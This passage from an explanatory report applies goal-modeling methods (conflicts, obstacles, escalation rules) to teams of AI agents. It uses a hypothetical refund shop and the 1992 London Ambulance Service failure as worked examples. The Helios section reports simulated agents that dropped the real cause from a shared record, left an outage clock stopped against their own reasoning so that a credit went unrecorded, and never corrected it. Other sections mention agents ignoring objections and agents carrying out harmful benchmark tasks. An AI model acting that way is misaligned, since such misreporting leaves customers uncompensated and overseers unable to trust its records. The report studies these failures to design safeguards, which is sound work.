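All these repairs require somebody to find the conflict beforehand, but a fixed order of authority does not. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that its broad goals may conflict and cannot settle what to do in complex cases, so OpenAI gives instructions levels of authority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, when two instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking one. Users and developers can override many of the defaults but none of the few hard rules. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a default against abuse, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should not get it.

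This helps the shop when a customer writes "ignore the freeze and send my money", because the owner's instructions outrank the message and nobody had to predict the exact words. But the order ranks instructions by their source, so the refund goal and the freeze, which both come from the owner, have the same rank.

Even then, there may be a rule for ties. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the version from early 2025, reports that explicit instructions override implicit ones within a level, and that later ones then override earlier ones. Both of the shop's rules are explicit, and the owner added the freeze later, so the freeze would take precedence. The owner may well want that after a month of fraud. But if the owner shortens the refund limit to 12 hours next spring and sends this as a new instruction, the refund rule would take precedence, and the payments agent would start paying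 flagged accounts, even though the owner only meant to change a deadline.

Delegation between agents raises the same problem. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude covers orchestrators, which are agents that give subtasks to other agents. An orchestrator acts as an operator (a business that deploys the model) or a user for its subagents, and it treats what they send back as information, not instructions. The constitution gives Anthropic, operators and users decreasing levels of trust, but this is not a strict hierarchy, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users.

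Suppose an orchestrator runs the shop's payments agent and fraud agent. It can order the payments agent to hold a refund, and the payments agent should normally comply. If the fraud agent reports a suspicious account, the orchestrator can consider the report but has no duty to act on it. These rules establish who may instruct whom, but they do not determine whether to hold the refund, because the owner gave the orchestrator both goals at the same rank. The orchestrator must now resolve the conflict, though it may know less about the claim than the two agents below it.

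The owner can rank the goals and tell every agent that the freeze comes before refunds. For this pair, the result is the same as exempting flagged accounts, and the honest customer still never gets paid. A ranking is quicker to write than a repair for each conflict, and it covers conflicts that nobody has found. However, it always sacrifices the lower goal, even when a better solution exists. No ranking of refunds and the freeze would lead an agent to the timed hold, which needs a new deadline and someone to work on Saturdays.

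An organization can sensibly resolve the conflicts it knows about and keep a ranking for the rest. The ranking should reflect how bad it is to break each goal, not who wrote the goal or when. A shop can make up for a late refund with an apology and a payment, but it cannot recall a transfer to a fraudster, so an agent has good reason to hold the money when it meets an unforeseen conflict.

### Choosing by degree

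Strict rankings work even worse for softgoals. If low fraud losses always came before fair treatment, the shop would never pay a refund, since every refund carries some risk of fraud. The owner has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

Softgoals can serve as criteria for this choice. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* gives the example of a meeting scheduler that can ask participants by email when they are free, read their electronic calendars, or assume default working days. Marking each option's effects on the softgoals with pluses and minuses gives little help, because tracing the marks up the goal graph leaves both email and calendars "undetermined".

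He then uses numbers. Each softgoal gets a weight, each option gets a score between 0 and 1 on each softgoal, and the total is the weighted sum:

| Softgoal | Weight | Email | Calendar | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fast answers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Little replanning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Few messages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

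Email scores clearly higher, but swapping the weights for accuracy and speed makes the calendar win by 0.67 to 0.65. The result therefore depends on a judgment about importance that nobody can test empirically. Van Lamsweerde makes the scores less arbitrary by deriving them from quantities such as the expected number of messages, but the weights remain a matter of opinion.

*Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) takes a stricter approach that avoids such weights. Letier and van Lamsweerde question what it would mean for a goal like "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7. Instead, they attach quality variables and objective functions to a goal. A quality variable is a measurable quantity that varies from case to case, such as the time between the first report of an incident and the arrival of an ambulance.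 An objective function is a figure computed from that variable that the organization wants to raise or lower, such as the share of incidents an ambulance reaches within 14 minutes. The British government's targets for London were 95% within 14 minutes and 50% within 8 minutes.

Equations connect the quality variables of a goal to those of its subgoals. In ambulance dispatch, for example, the response time is the time to mobilize an ambulance, plus the expected driving time, plus any delay on the way. From estimates of how each part varies, a modeler can compute how often the total stays under 14 minutes. Letier and van Lamsweerde compared three designs this way, using plausible but invented estimates. The paper-based system met the limit for 84% of incidents. Automating the recording of calls and the choice of ambulance raised this to 93%, and also automating the orders to crews raised it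 to 95%.

The fully automated design cut the average time to send out an ambulance from 80 to 50 seconds. But dispatchers no longer spoke to the crews, so the time to notice a failed order rose from two minutes to four, a drawback that matters for AI agents too. With more frequent failures and less accurate information about which ambulances were free, the share fell to 90%.

The shop can use the same approach to compare its repairs. Suppose it receives 1,000 valid and 50 fraudulent claims a month, each for $50. The fraud agent flags the accounts behind 60 of the valid claims and 40 of the fraudulent ones. Under the timed hold, the reviewer clears 57 of the 60 valid claims in time but also clears 4 of the 40 fraudulent ones by mistake. Everything else works on time, and the weekend shifts cost $600 a month.

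| Policy | Valid claims paid within 24 hours | Fraudulent claims paid | Monthly cost of fraud and weekend shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 100% | 50 | $2,500 |
| Flagged accounts exempt from the refund goal | 94% | 10 | $500 |
| Timed hold | 99.7% | 14 | $1,300 |

The timed hold costs $800 more than the exemption and pays another 57 honest customers, so the extra cost is about $14 per additional customer. The owner still has to decide whether that is worth it, but this is much easier than deciding whether to give fairness a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. The shop can also check these figures against its records later and correct them.

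A target below 100% can even remove a conflict. If the goal is to pay 95% of valid claims within 24 hours, the shop can keep the permanent freeze as long as the fraud agent flags the accounts behind no more than 50 of the 1,000 valid claims. But the percentage doesn't show which customers are left out. If the fraud agent tends to flag people who have recently moved, the same customers may miss the 24-hour payment every time while the shop meets its target.

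The calculations also assume that the basic quantities vary independently. In their model of the mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that the pump and the flood alarm relied on the same water sensor, so one fault could disable both. Agents that run on the same language model may also make correlated errors. If so, multiplying their separate error rates would greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

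### Leaving conflicts in place

Perhaps an organization should not try to remove all its conflicts. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms mostly don't. Each department works on its own part of a problem and settles for results that are good enough, and the firm attends to conflicting goals one at a time. A firm under pressure to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers may do first one and then the other, so it never has to work out how much of one goal to give up for the other.

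The shop's owner seems to have done the same, adding the freeze after a bad month without going back to the refund goal.

In *Leveraging Inconsistency in Software Development* (2000), Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and Alessandra Russo argued that keeping every description in a software project consistent at all times can do more harm than good, and that developers may sensibly ignore an inconsistency, put off dealing with it or limit its effects. Robinson and colleagues add that inconsistent requirements often reflect real differences between people, which developers need to see. If an analyst quietly rewrites the sales and finance goals to make them consistent, the two managers may never learn that they disagree about discounts. A conflict that the analyst puts off may also disappear when somebody resolves a related one.

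These are good reasons to leave a conflict in a goal model while people discuss it, but weaker reasons to leave it in the instructions of AI agents already at work, because the agents may lack the ways people have of coping with conflicting goals.

One of these is time. A firm can attend to its goals in turn if their consequences build up slowly and somebody remembers which goal it has neglected. But the freeze applies to every flagged account as soon as the payments agent receives it. A clerk who had to refuse money to a regular customer would probably tell the owner after one or two angry phone calls. Here, the complaints go to the support agent instead of the payments agent. The support agent is instructed to close conversations quickly, so it may apologize and close them without reporting the problem.

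People can also resolve conflicts by talking informally. A clerk and an accountant with conflicting orders can discuss the case over lunch and agree on an exception. AI agents can communicate only through the channels they are given, and adding more may not be enough. In Anthropic's simulated consultancies, busy agents ignored colleagues who raised objections, and in Outshift's staged debates, the agents usually agreed on the wrong outcome. Relying on two agents to settle their conflicting goals is therefore risky when the outcome matters.

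Software has some advantages over people here, though. A payments agent can check a list of 200 known conflicts before every transfer, which would be too tedious for a clerk. It can also record each case, so that the owner learns after a week how often refunds and the freeze clash. An organization can use this to tolerate a conflict deliberately. It lists the boundary condition, names a person to decide, and tells the agents what to do until then. This works well if the interim step is easy to undo. For example, the sales agent can draft an offer with 10% off and the finance agent one at full price, and a manager can choose before either goes to the customer.

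For the shop, the interim step would be to keep the money, tell the customer about the hold and ask the owner. This works only for conflicts that somebody has already found, because an agent cannot look up a boundary condition that isn't on the list. It also depends on the owner answering. If the owner doesn't read messages until nine on Monday, the customer from Friday evening again waits 63 hours.

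## What can stop a single goal from being met

If the owner reads no messages until Monday, the shop misses its refund goal even though no other goal interferes. The same would happen if the bank were down for a day. Requirements engineers call this kind of circumstance an obstacle, and people tend to overlook obstacles when they first draft goals. For example, a scientific journal may want every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer can have the wrong deadline in mind or receive a file that won't open.

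Van Lamsweerde and Letier define the notion exactly. A statement O is an obstacle to a goal G, given the domain properties Dom, if two things hold:

1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first condition means that the goal fails in every course of events in which O and the domain properties hold. The shop's payments agent has the goal "claim approved ⇒ ◊≤4h claim paid", and the shop can send money only while the bank's payment system is working. If the shop approves a claim and the system is down for the next four hours, the goal fails. A one-hour outage is not an obstacle, because the agent can still pay in the other three hours.

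The second condition excludes circumstances that can't occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might worry that the alarm stays silent during startup. If the device is never starting up and running at the same time, that silence can't stop the goal from being met, so there is no reason to spend money preventing it.

An obstacle is a divergence with only one goal, and O is its boundary condition. Dropping a goal from a divergence must leave conditions that can hold together. Here only O and the domain properties remain, so O must be possible given those properties. The software that searches for divergences doesn't accept the plain negation of a goal, but van Lamsweerde and Letier do, and they use it to find more informative obstacles.

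### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O1 to On is complete for a goal G if

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

In words, the goal holds whenever none of the listed obstacles occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the plane with the thrust reversers to show how much this depends on Dom. The software relies on the assumption that the wheels are turning whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Engineers know three facts about turning wheels:

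- they turn only if they are out
- they turn only if nothing blocks them
- they turn only if the plane is not aquaplaning

Each fact gives one obstacle: the plane is moving on the runway with its wheels not out, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning. Suppose none of the three occurs, so the plane is moving on the runway with its wheels out and free, and it is not aquaplaning. The wheels still might not be turning, because each fact gives only a necessary condition for turning. To prove that the list is complete, the engineers also need to assume that these conditions together are enough to make the wheels turn. If somebody later discovers a fourth way for wheels to stay still, that assumption was false and the list was never complete, even though the proof contained no mistake.

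A modeler can always complete a list by adding a catch-all. In this example, the catch-all is that the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are out and free, and it is not aquaplaning, but the wheels aren't turning. If the model includes the extra fact, the catch-all is impossible and the modeler removes it. Otherwise it stays as a reminder to look for further causes.

For an AI agent, the list of obstacles will probably always need the catch-all "the agent doesn't pay although nothing prevents it." Suppose the bank is working, the shop has enough money, the customer's details are right, and the payments agent can see the approval. The modeler can conclude that the agent pays only by knowing that an agent in this position always sends the transfer. Somebody could check this in the code of an ordinary program, but nobody can vouch for it with a language model. The shop therefore needs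 a response that works even when the cause is unknown.

### Finding obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from goals that a single agent is responsible for, because obstacles to broad goals are too vague to act on. For a goal of the form C ⇒ ◊T, the procedure is short:

1. Negate the goal, which gives ◊(C ∧ □¬T): at some point C holds and T never follows.
2. Find something that T requires, in other words a domain property T ⇒ P.
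3. Replace ¬T with ¬P, which gives the obstacle ◊(C ∧ □¬P).
4. Repeat with other requirements of T, or with the requirements of P, until the obstacles are specific enough to resolve.

One example is the goal that people attend a meeting if they are invited, know about it and find it convenient. They can attend only if the meeting takes place, the date and location still suit them, and they have the right date in mind. The obstacles are therefore an indefinite postponement, a last-minute impediment and a participant's mistaken belief about the date.

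If the facts are not already in the model, the modeler can ask an expert what T requires and write down the answers. In the shop, the modeler could ask whoever set up the payment system, "What has to be true for money to leave our account?" This is easier to answer than "What could go wrong?"

Patterns save some of this work, as they do in refinement. One pattern describes starvation, as when a library wants every reader to eventually get the book they request, but each time a copy comes back, somebody else may borrow it first. The same could happen in the shop if the employee who reviews held claims always takes the largest one next. A customer with a small claim could then wait forever, even though the employee never stops working.

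Checklists take even less work, but they guarantee nothing. If an agent depends on information to meet its goal, the information may be missing, late or wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier divide wrong beliefs further, and their categories suit agents that pass text to one another:

| Source of the wrong belief | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Wrong information from the provider | The customer sends a photo of a different kettle |
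| Corruption on the way | The support agent drops a digit when it copies the order number |
| Outdated information | The fraud agent flags the claim just after the support agent reads its status |
| Forgotten information | The order number was in an early message that the model no longer has in view |
| Wrong inference | The claims agent takes a shadow in the photo for a crack |
| Confusion | The agent mixes up two orders by the same customer, or dollars and euros |

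How thoroughly to search for obstacles should depend on what is at stake. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend an exhaustive search for safety and security goals and a lighter one for the rest. *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, a later paper by Alrajeh, Kramer, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, acknowledges that the existing formal techniques had limited applicability or were resource-intensive. A small organization would probably do best with the checklist and a few questions to the right people.

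### Resolving an obstacle

Suppose a customer has given an account number that the bank rejects, and nobody corrects it within four hours of approval. The shop can try to eliminate this obstacle, make it rarer or tolerate it:

| Strategy | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Have the support agent check the number with the bank before it logs the claim |
| Another agent | Let the order system supply the account that the customer paid from |
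| Reduction | Warn customers that a wrong number will delay their money |
| Weakening the goal | Apply the four-hour limit only to claims with a number that the bank accepts |
| Restoration | Ask for a new number and pay within four hours of receiving it |
| Mitigation | Offer store credit at once |
| Doing nothing | Accept a handful of late refunds a year |

In a stronger form of mitigation, the goal fails but the broader goal above it still succeeds. The payments agent's four hours are part of the 24 hours allowed for the whole refund. If the claims agent approved the claim ten hours after the customer submitted it, 14 hours are left. The shop can miss the four-hour limit, get the right number in the evening and still pay the customer on time.

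The choice depends on how likely the obstacle is, how many goals it affects and how bad the consequences are. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave this calculation to risk analysis, but they warn against choosing too early, since an obstacle that looks harmless may block an important goal that nobody has written down yet. As with conflicts, one repair can remove several obstacles or create new ones. For example, paying refunds to the original account would prevent typing errors and some fraud.

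### The London Ambulance Service

On October 26, 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched fully to a computer system that took calls, tracked ambulances and chose which one to send. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the system needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews supplied part of this information by pressing status buttons on a terminal in the vehicle, which sent the data by radio.

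As the day got busier, the system lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one from far away when another was closer. It also reported mismatches faster than staff could deal with them, and the growing queue of messages slowed it down. People still waiting for an ambulance called again, and at the peak calls rang for about ten minutes on average before anyone answered. The inquiry team found that the days were not exceptionally busy and that the computer had mostly done what its designers intended, but that the design had fatal flaws. On November 4 the system failed again, this time by crashing. No coroner's court concluded that a late ambulance had caused a death.

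Van Lamsweerde and Letier rebuilt the system's goal graph from the inquiry report. They began with the goal that every incident gets resolved and refined it into subgoals until each had one responsible agent, such as the dispatch software, the radio network, the station printer, the terminal or the crew. Then they looked for obstacles to each subgoal.

One of the crew's goals is that an ambulance sent to an incident no more than 11 minutes away arrives within 11 minutes. Its negation is that the ambulance doesn't arrive in that time. To find out why, van Lamsweerde and Letier used a pattern that asks what has to stay true along the way. The crew has to remain assigned to the incident, and the remaining distance has to keep shrinking. If either stops being true, there is an obstacle, and each obstacle has more specific causes:

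- **The ambulance is no longer on its way to this incident**
  - the crew confuses the location
  - the crew forgets the destination
  - somebody cancels the order
- **The ambulance has stopped or is going the wrong way**
  - it has broken down or had an accident
  - it is stuck in traffic
  - the crew is lost in an unfamiliar part of the city
  - the crew has to follow a diversion

They then compared the obstacles with what had happened in 1992. Their published lists cover two goals, getting the chosen ambulance on its way and knowing that it is on its way. Eight of the 35 main entries have an event from the failures beside them. For instance, they list radio congestion and black spots beside the obstacle of an order not reaching the station, and crews pressing the buttons in the wrong order beside the obstacle of a crew pressing the wrong button. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier,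 the other 27 could have happened but didn't.

Another ambulance taking the order caused many of the reported failures. The system sent an order for one vehicle to the station's printer, and the crew left in a different one. The system then believed that the first vehicle was busy and the second was free. Van Lamsweerde and Letier considered five ways to resolve this:

- The crew tells the radio operator which vehicle it took, and the operator corrects the record.
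- A person or a barrier stops any ambulance from leaving unless its own terminal shows an order.
- The printed order leaves out the location, which appears only on the terminal in the chosen vehicle. This is risky if terminals often break down.
- The system asks the station for an ambulance and lets the crews choose which one.
- The service rewards crews for taking the right vehicle.

The service fell back on something like the fourth option. From the afternoon of October 27, stations again had some freedom to decide which vehicle to send, and the inquiry team judged that this worked reasonably well until the computer system crashed on November 4. But the service also brought back paper records and added call-takers, so the improvement can't be credited to the crews' choice alone.

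Weakening a goal can move the problem to another goal. An ambulance can break down on the way, so van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken the goal of arriving to cover only ambulances that don't break down first. The crew can now meet its goal, but an injured person still needs an ambulance. The neighboring goal in the graph therefore has to be strengthened to require that, for every reported incident, the service sends an ambulance that doesn't break down before it arrives. That goal also has obvious obstacles, so somebody has to plan for a replacement vehicle.

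### Coverage with hindsight

Van Lamsweerde and Letier claim that their obstacles cover the problems in both failures and many others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built the model from the report on those failures. That report, from South West Thames Regional Health Authority, lists reasons why the system lost track of vehicles, including black spots, overloaded radio channels, crews not pressing buttons, and crews in different vehicles. The list includes nearly all the events that van Lamsweerde and Letier place beside their obstacles.

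Hindsight can also affect the goals. Someone who has read the report knows to model the crew, the terminal and the radio network as separate agents with separate goals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that dividing a system into finer-grained agents yields more detailed obstacles. A modeler in 1991 might have written "the ambulance reports its status" as a single goal.

Broad obstacles also make it easy to claim that a list covers a failure. The system crashed on November 4 because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time a vehicle was sent out, and after three weeks none was left. The lists do not mention this failure. "The order isn't sent" covers it in a sense, since a crashed computer sends nothing, but that obstacle is only the negation of the goal. It would have been unreasonable to expect a goal model to include the programming error, but a modeler could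 have asked what would happen if the main computer stopped. The backup computer didn't take over, and nobody had tested whether it would do so while the service was still using printers.

The obstacle trees also don't show how a failure can worsen its own causes. In October, messages that staff had not dealt with generated more messages, which slowed the system and delayed ambulances, so more people called back. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations of obstacles made the failures worse, and they recommend resolving such combinations first.

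Still, the method would probably have helped. The inquiry team found that the project had not tried to foresee fully the effects of inaccurate or incomplete data. The checklist includes this question for every agent that needs information, so asking it doesn't require hindsight. It is less certain that managers would have listened, since they had ignored advice from many outside sources about the tight timetable and the risks.

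The meeting scheduler offers somewhat better evidence. Colin Potts, who introduced the idea of an obstacle in 1995, had found 17 obstacles for it informally. Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived all 17 and about a dozen more, but here too they knew the list they were trying to match. A fair test would have modelers write down the obstacles before a system starts, then compare them with what goes wrong in its first year.

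An organization can use past failures to extend its list of obstacles. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats observed failures of machine-learning systems as evidence of obstacles. In its example, a system for detecting pedestrians can fail because the weather is bad or because a pedestrian is too small. Bad weather challenges the assumption that people are visible, while a missed child in clear weather challenges the assumption that the system can detect any visible person. Knowing which assumption is in doubt helps the engineers choose a remedy. For small pedestrians, they can add children to the training data, stop assuming that the system detects small pedestrians, or make the car brake when the system is unsure.

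### A false record at Helios

AI agents that share records face much the same obstacle as the ambulance service did. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Rohit Krishnan describes an experiment with Helios Field Services, a simulated service company with email, chat, work orders and a billing system. Five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customer success, engineering, and risk and compliance, had to deal with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical. Evidence about the cause arrived gradually, and all five agents received the decisive piece in about the fifth round.

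By then the agents had nearly settled on a different explanation. A decision to hold an approval was part of the cause, but the finance agent wrote about "release timing" and did not mention the hold. The engineering agent read this and described the release sequence, also omitting the hold. The operations agent then changed the work order to "monitoring". Each note made sense for its author's role, but by the sixth round the company's record no longer contained the cause.

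The error also reached the billing system. Helios measures how long an outage lasts, and if it passes a limit, the company owes the customer a credit and has to review the case. The outage had passed the limit, but the agents left the outage clock stopped, which contradicted their own written reasons. After the decisive evidence arrived, they wrote five more reports without correcting anything. A single agent running the same scenario with the same random seeds did not gradually adopt the false story.

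In a goal model, the clock needs an accuracy goal, such as "the clock runs for as long as the outage lasts". The checklist explains the first rounds well, when finance supplied incomplete information and engineering drew a wrong conclusion from it. It doesn't explain why the agents left the record alone after the fifth round, when they had the right information. Strange Loop Canon attributes this to agents sticking to their first account and doing nothing outside their job descriptions, but labels the explanation speculation. If it is right, the obstacle is a missing restoration goal, because nobody has the job of correcting the record when new evidence contradicts it.

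Some earlier versions of Krishnan's experiment, in which the agents stayed accurate, support this reading. In some of these, the agents had instructions to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, and in others every agent could see the same lasting memo. Krishnan changed the set-up until the agents drifted, and removed these features because they made the test too easy, but a company would want to keep them. The shop could give the claims agent the goal of correcting a claim's status within an hour of any evidence against it, and keep one history of each claim that all four agents can read.

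The experiment is one author's work, and it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and Krishnan searched for a setting that would produce the failure. Each of the five agents also had access to only some of the company's systems. The single agent presumably had access to more of them, so it may have done better because it had more information rather than because it worked alone. Testing a team of five with full access would help separate the two explanations.

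### When to hand over to a person

If no list of obstacles for an AI agent is complete, the organization needs a rule for when the agent should stop and call a person. Almohammadi and colleagues at the University of Birmingham derive such rules from obstacle models. In their model for an agent that looks after an elderly resident, the two main obstacles are that a sensor fails without anyone noticing and that the resident loses trust in the agent. They assign a response to each level of risk before the agent starts work.

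Their score combines three quantities:

score = min(1, P × S / T)

- P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of times the agent has recently prompted the resident
- S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L is the resident's response time divided by the expected time, R is the share of prompts they refuse, and A is the share of tasks they abandon
- T is the resident's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls after each action, faster when the score is high

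If a resident takes 15 seconds to answer instead of 5, refuses 20% of prompts and abandons 10% of tasks, S is 1.58. After five prompts, if trust has fallen to 0.6, the score is about 0.56. In the standard setting, the agent must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safe mode when the score reaches 0.6, and a person takes over at a higher, critical limit.

This score mostly measures how often the agent has prompted the resident and how badly the resident has responded, so it stays low if a resident promptly accepts the wrong pills. Almohammadi and colleagues call it a measure of regret, meaning a comparison between the agent's action and a better one it could have chosen, but the formula contains no alternative action.

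The first test simulated 100 runs of 100 steps each, with the user resisting the agent in 70% of steps on average. Almohammadi and colleagues compared the full rule with a version that kept trust fixed and a sensor-only rule that reacted only to surprising sensor readings. When the sensor froze, 0% of runs ended in silent failure under the full rule, compared with 34% under fixed trust and 96% under the sensor-only rule. The full rule first intervened after about 4 steps, compared with 72 for the sensor-only rule.

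The sensor rule was unlikely to work, since its only input was the sensor that had frozen. The simulation still shows that an escalation rule should not depend on a single source of information, and that the threshold matters. With the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.6, almost every run broke the rule's own safety requirements. But the users were synthetic, and an alarm counted as false only if the score was below the threshold, regardless of the actual danger.

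The second test applied the rule afterwards to the records of seven language models. Its 208 scenarios came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools:

| Model | Refused or blocked without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.6% |
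| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 0% | 0% |
| Hermes-405B | 0% | 0% |

Only the first two models improved noticeably. For Claude, the rule blocked another 14 scenarios. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rule strengthens a model's existing safety training but cannot replace that training, because the other models carry out the harmful task before the score gets high enough.

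Differences in measurement could also explain the results. According to the table of results, the two models that improved were the only two that researchers tested with working tools. The other five received the request as plain chat, and researchers used a keyword search to detect refusals. A model that answered "I do not have access to those tools" was counted as complying. The low figures for these five models may therefore be due as much to the test as to the models.

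In this test, the score also depended on knowing the kind of harm in advance. There was no resident whose response time could be measured, so Almohammadi and colleagues instead used a weight for each kind of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright violations. With these weights and no refusals or abandoned tasks, the score passes 0.6 at the second tool call for cybercrime but only at the seventh for copyright. An agent could finish a short task before the score reaches that level. And if the organization already knows that a request is for cybercrime, it has no reason to allow even the first call.

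The shop can still derive escalation rules from obstacles, but it should measure progress toward the goal. The tactic of ending a cause before a conflict develops also works for obstacles. The payments agent misses its goal only if an approved claim stays unpaid for four hours, so a simple timer could alert an employee after three, leaving an hour to pay by hand. This works whether the bank rejected the account number, the agent misread the list or the model did something nobody can explain. The timer should run outside the payments agent, because an agent that misses a payment may also fail to report it.

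## Goal models in real organizations and what they cost

Somebody has to write down the shop's goals, conflicts and obstacles, and correct them whenever the shop changes. This is a small job with four agents and one objective. In a larger organization, the main burden is people's time, and the evidence on how much time it takes comes from projects without AI agents.

### The KAOS projects at CEDITI

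CEDITI, a company that grew out of the University of Louvain, used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, which van Lamsweerde summarized in his 2004 keynote. The systems ranged from a newspaper's back office to steel production, supermarket discounts and hospital emergency services. The consultants delivered a model and a requirements document, typically of 100 to 300 pages, which their software generated from the model. For seven projects the keynote gives the size of the model:

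| Model | Goals | Requirements | Agents | Goals and requirements per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 160 | 80 | 6.6 |
| B | 56 | 50 | 24 | 4.4 |
| C | 141 | 164 | 32 | 9.5 |
| D | 341 | 256 | 8 | 74.6 |
| E | 640 | 440 | 315 | 3.4 |
| F | 171 | 311 | 116 | 4.2 |
| G | 151 | 108 | 21 | 12.3 |

The goals column evidently excludes requirements (goals assigned to a single software agent), since models C and F have more requirements than goals. Model E has 1,080 goals and requirements combined.

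Agents are entries in a model and include people and devices, so all the nurses in a hospital count as one agent if they have the same goals. The number of agents is a poor guide to the size of a model. Model D has nearly 600 goals and requirements for eight agents, and model E has fewer than twice as many for 315 agents.

A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months, with one or two consultants working for 2 to 5 months. They typically divided their time like this:

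| Work | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 16% |
| Writing up the interviews and studying other sources | 27% |
| Modeling goals, objects, agents and operations | 33% |
| Checking the model with the people concerned, negotiating alternatives, revising | 9% |
| Other | 15% |

The consultants spent 43% of their time finding out what the organization does and wants, which was more than they spent modeling it. Automating all of the modeling would have saved them a third of their time.

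Van Lamsweerde doesn't break the effort down by model, so the effort per goal can only be estimated roughly. The models in the table have a median of 171 goals and a median of 164 requirements, or 335 together. If a medium-sized project produced a model of about that size, each goal or requirement took 1.5 to 4 hours, including the interviews and paperwork. At that rate, a model of the shop with 30 goals would take one to three weeks. The owner could probably do it faster, already knowing most of what a consultant would have to ask.

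Managers studied the goal models carefully, especially the alternative ways to refine a goal and who would be responsible for what, but took little interest in diagrams of software objects. In most projects, the customers agreed that the requirements document was far better than any they had seen.

Most of the projects involved no formal analysis. The consultants used refinement patterns informally, which still helped them find missing goals and overlooked alternatives. They presumably also found most conflicts by reading and talking. The projects are therefore better evidence for asking the questions behind the formal definitions than for writing goals in temporal logic.

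In several projects, consultants struggled with goals that a system can meet only partly, say in a certain percentage of cases, because they had no simple and precise way to reason about such goals. Letier and van Lamsweerde published their quality variables the same year in response to this problem. Anyone who models AI agents will face it with nearly every goal.

All this evidence comes from a developer of the method, writing about a company that sold it. Nobody ran the same projects without goal models for comparison. The customers were judging a requirements document, and van Lamsweerde concedes that good requirements don't reveal much about the quality of the finished product. He also calls building good models far from trivial and thinks less skilled analysts need more help with it.

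### Which concepts architects understood

Two studies in the Netherlands show more clearly how people manage without a KAOS expert in charge. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering and Enterprise Architecture*, Engelsman and Wieringa (2012) combined concepts from KAOS, i* and other methods into a language for enterprise architects, who map how an organization's business, software and hardware fit together. Engelsman worked for BiZZdesign, the firm that supplied the software for drawing the models. Because they were testing their own product, their unfavorable findings are more believable than their favorable ones.

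Six architects tried the language at an agency with about 3,000 employees that pays out state pensions and child support. They had one day of training, and Engelsman visited every two weeks to review their models. They used stakeholders, goals and decomposition (the language's word for refinement) as intended, but they confused goals with several related concepts. For example, they entered "the use of marketing techniques must be improved" as a requirement, although no single part of the system could be responsible for it.

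The architects never used the symbol for a conflict between goals. They explained that the agency's stakeholders had no conflicting goals, and that they saw no difference between a conflict and one goal having a bad effect on another. Engelsman and Wieringa accepted this. But the agency wanted both to cut costs and to keep answering requests on time, while the government was facing large budget cuts. These goals are compatible until the agency has too few people left to answer in time, which is the kind of boundary condition described in the formal definition of divergence. The architects seem to have looked for stakeholders who disagreed, but goals can diverge even when no stakeholders disagree.

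Engelsman then reduced the language to a few concepts and modeled a water company with about 500 employees. The company's architect understood the result without any training. But Engelsman often couldn't tell whose goal something was from the company's documents or a first interview with the architect. Perhaps everyone agreed on the goals, so nobody recorded an owner, or perhaps people disagreed so much that naming one was dangerous. Either way, an AI agent that finds a conflict between two such goals has no named owner to ask about it.

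For a second study, Engelsman and Wieringa (2014), in *Understandability of Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Concepts for Enterprise Architects*, marked the homework of 19 practitioners on a modeling course. All had at least five years of experience as an architect or in a similar role. They drew 246 diagrams of real problems in their organizations, with nine elements per diagram on average. Their results for five of the concepts were:

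| Concept | People who used it | People who always used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | 19 | 19 |
| Influence of one goal on another | 16 | 15 |
| Goal | 19 | 13 |
| Requirement | 18 | 11 |
| Decomposition | 13 | 5 |

Engelsman and Wieringa report that 26% of people understood decomposition, but they count the six who never used it as not understanding it. Among those who used it, 38% understood it. The measure is also strict, because a single mistake with a concept counts as not understanding it. Of the six people who made mistakes with goals, five still used the concept correctly at least 82% of the time.

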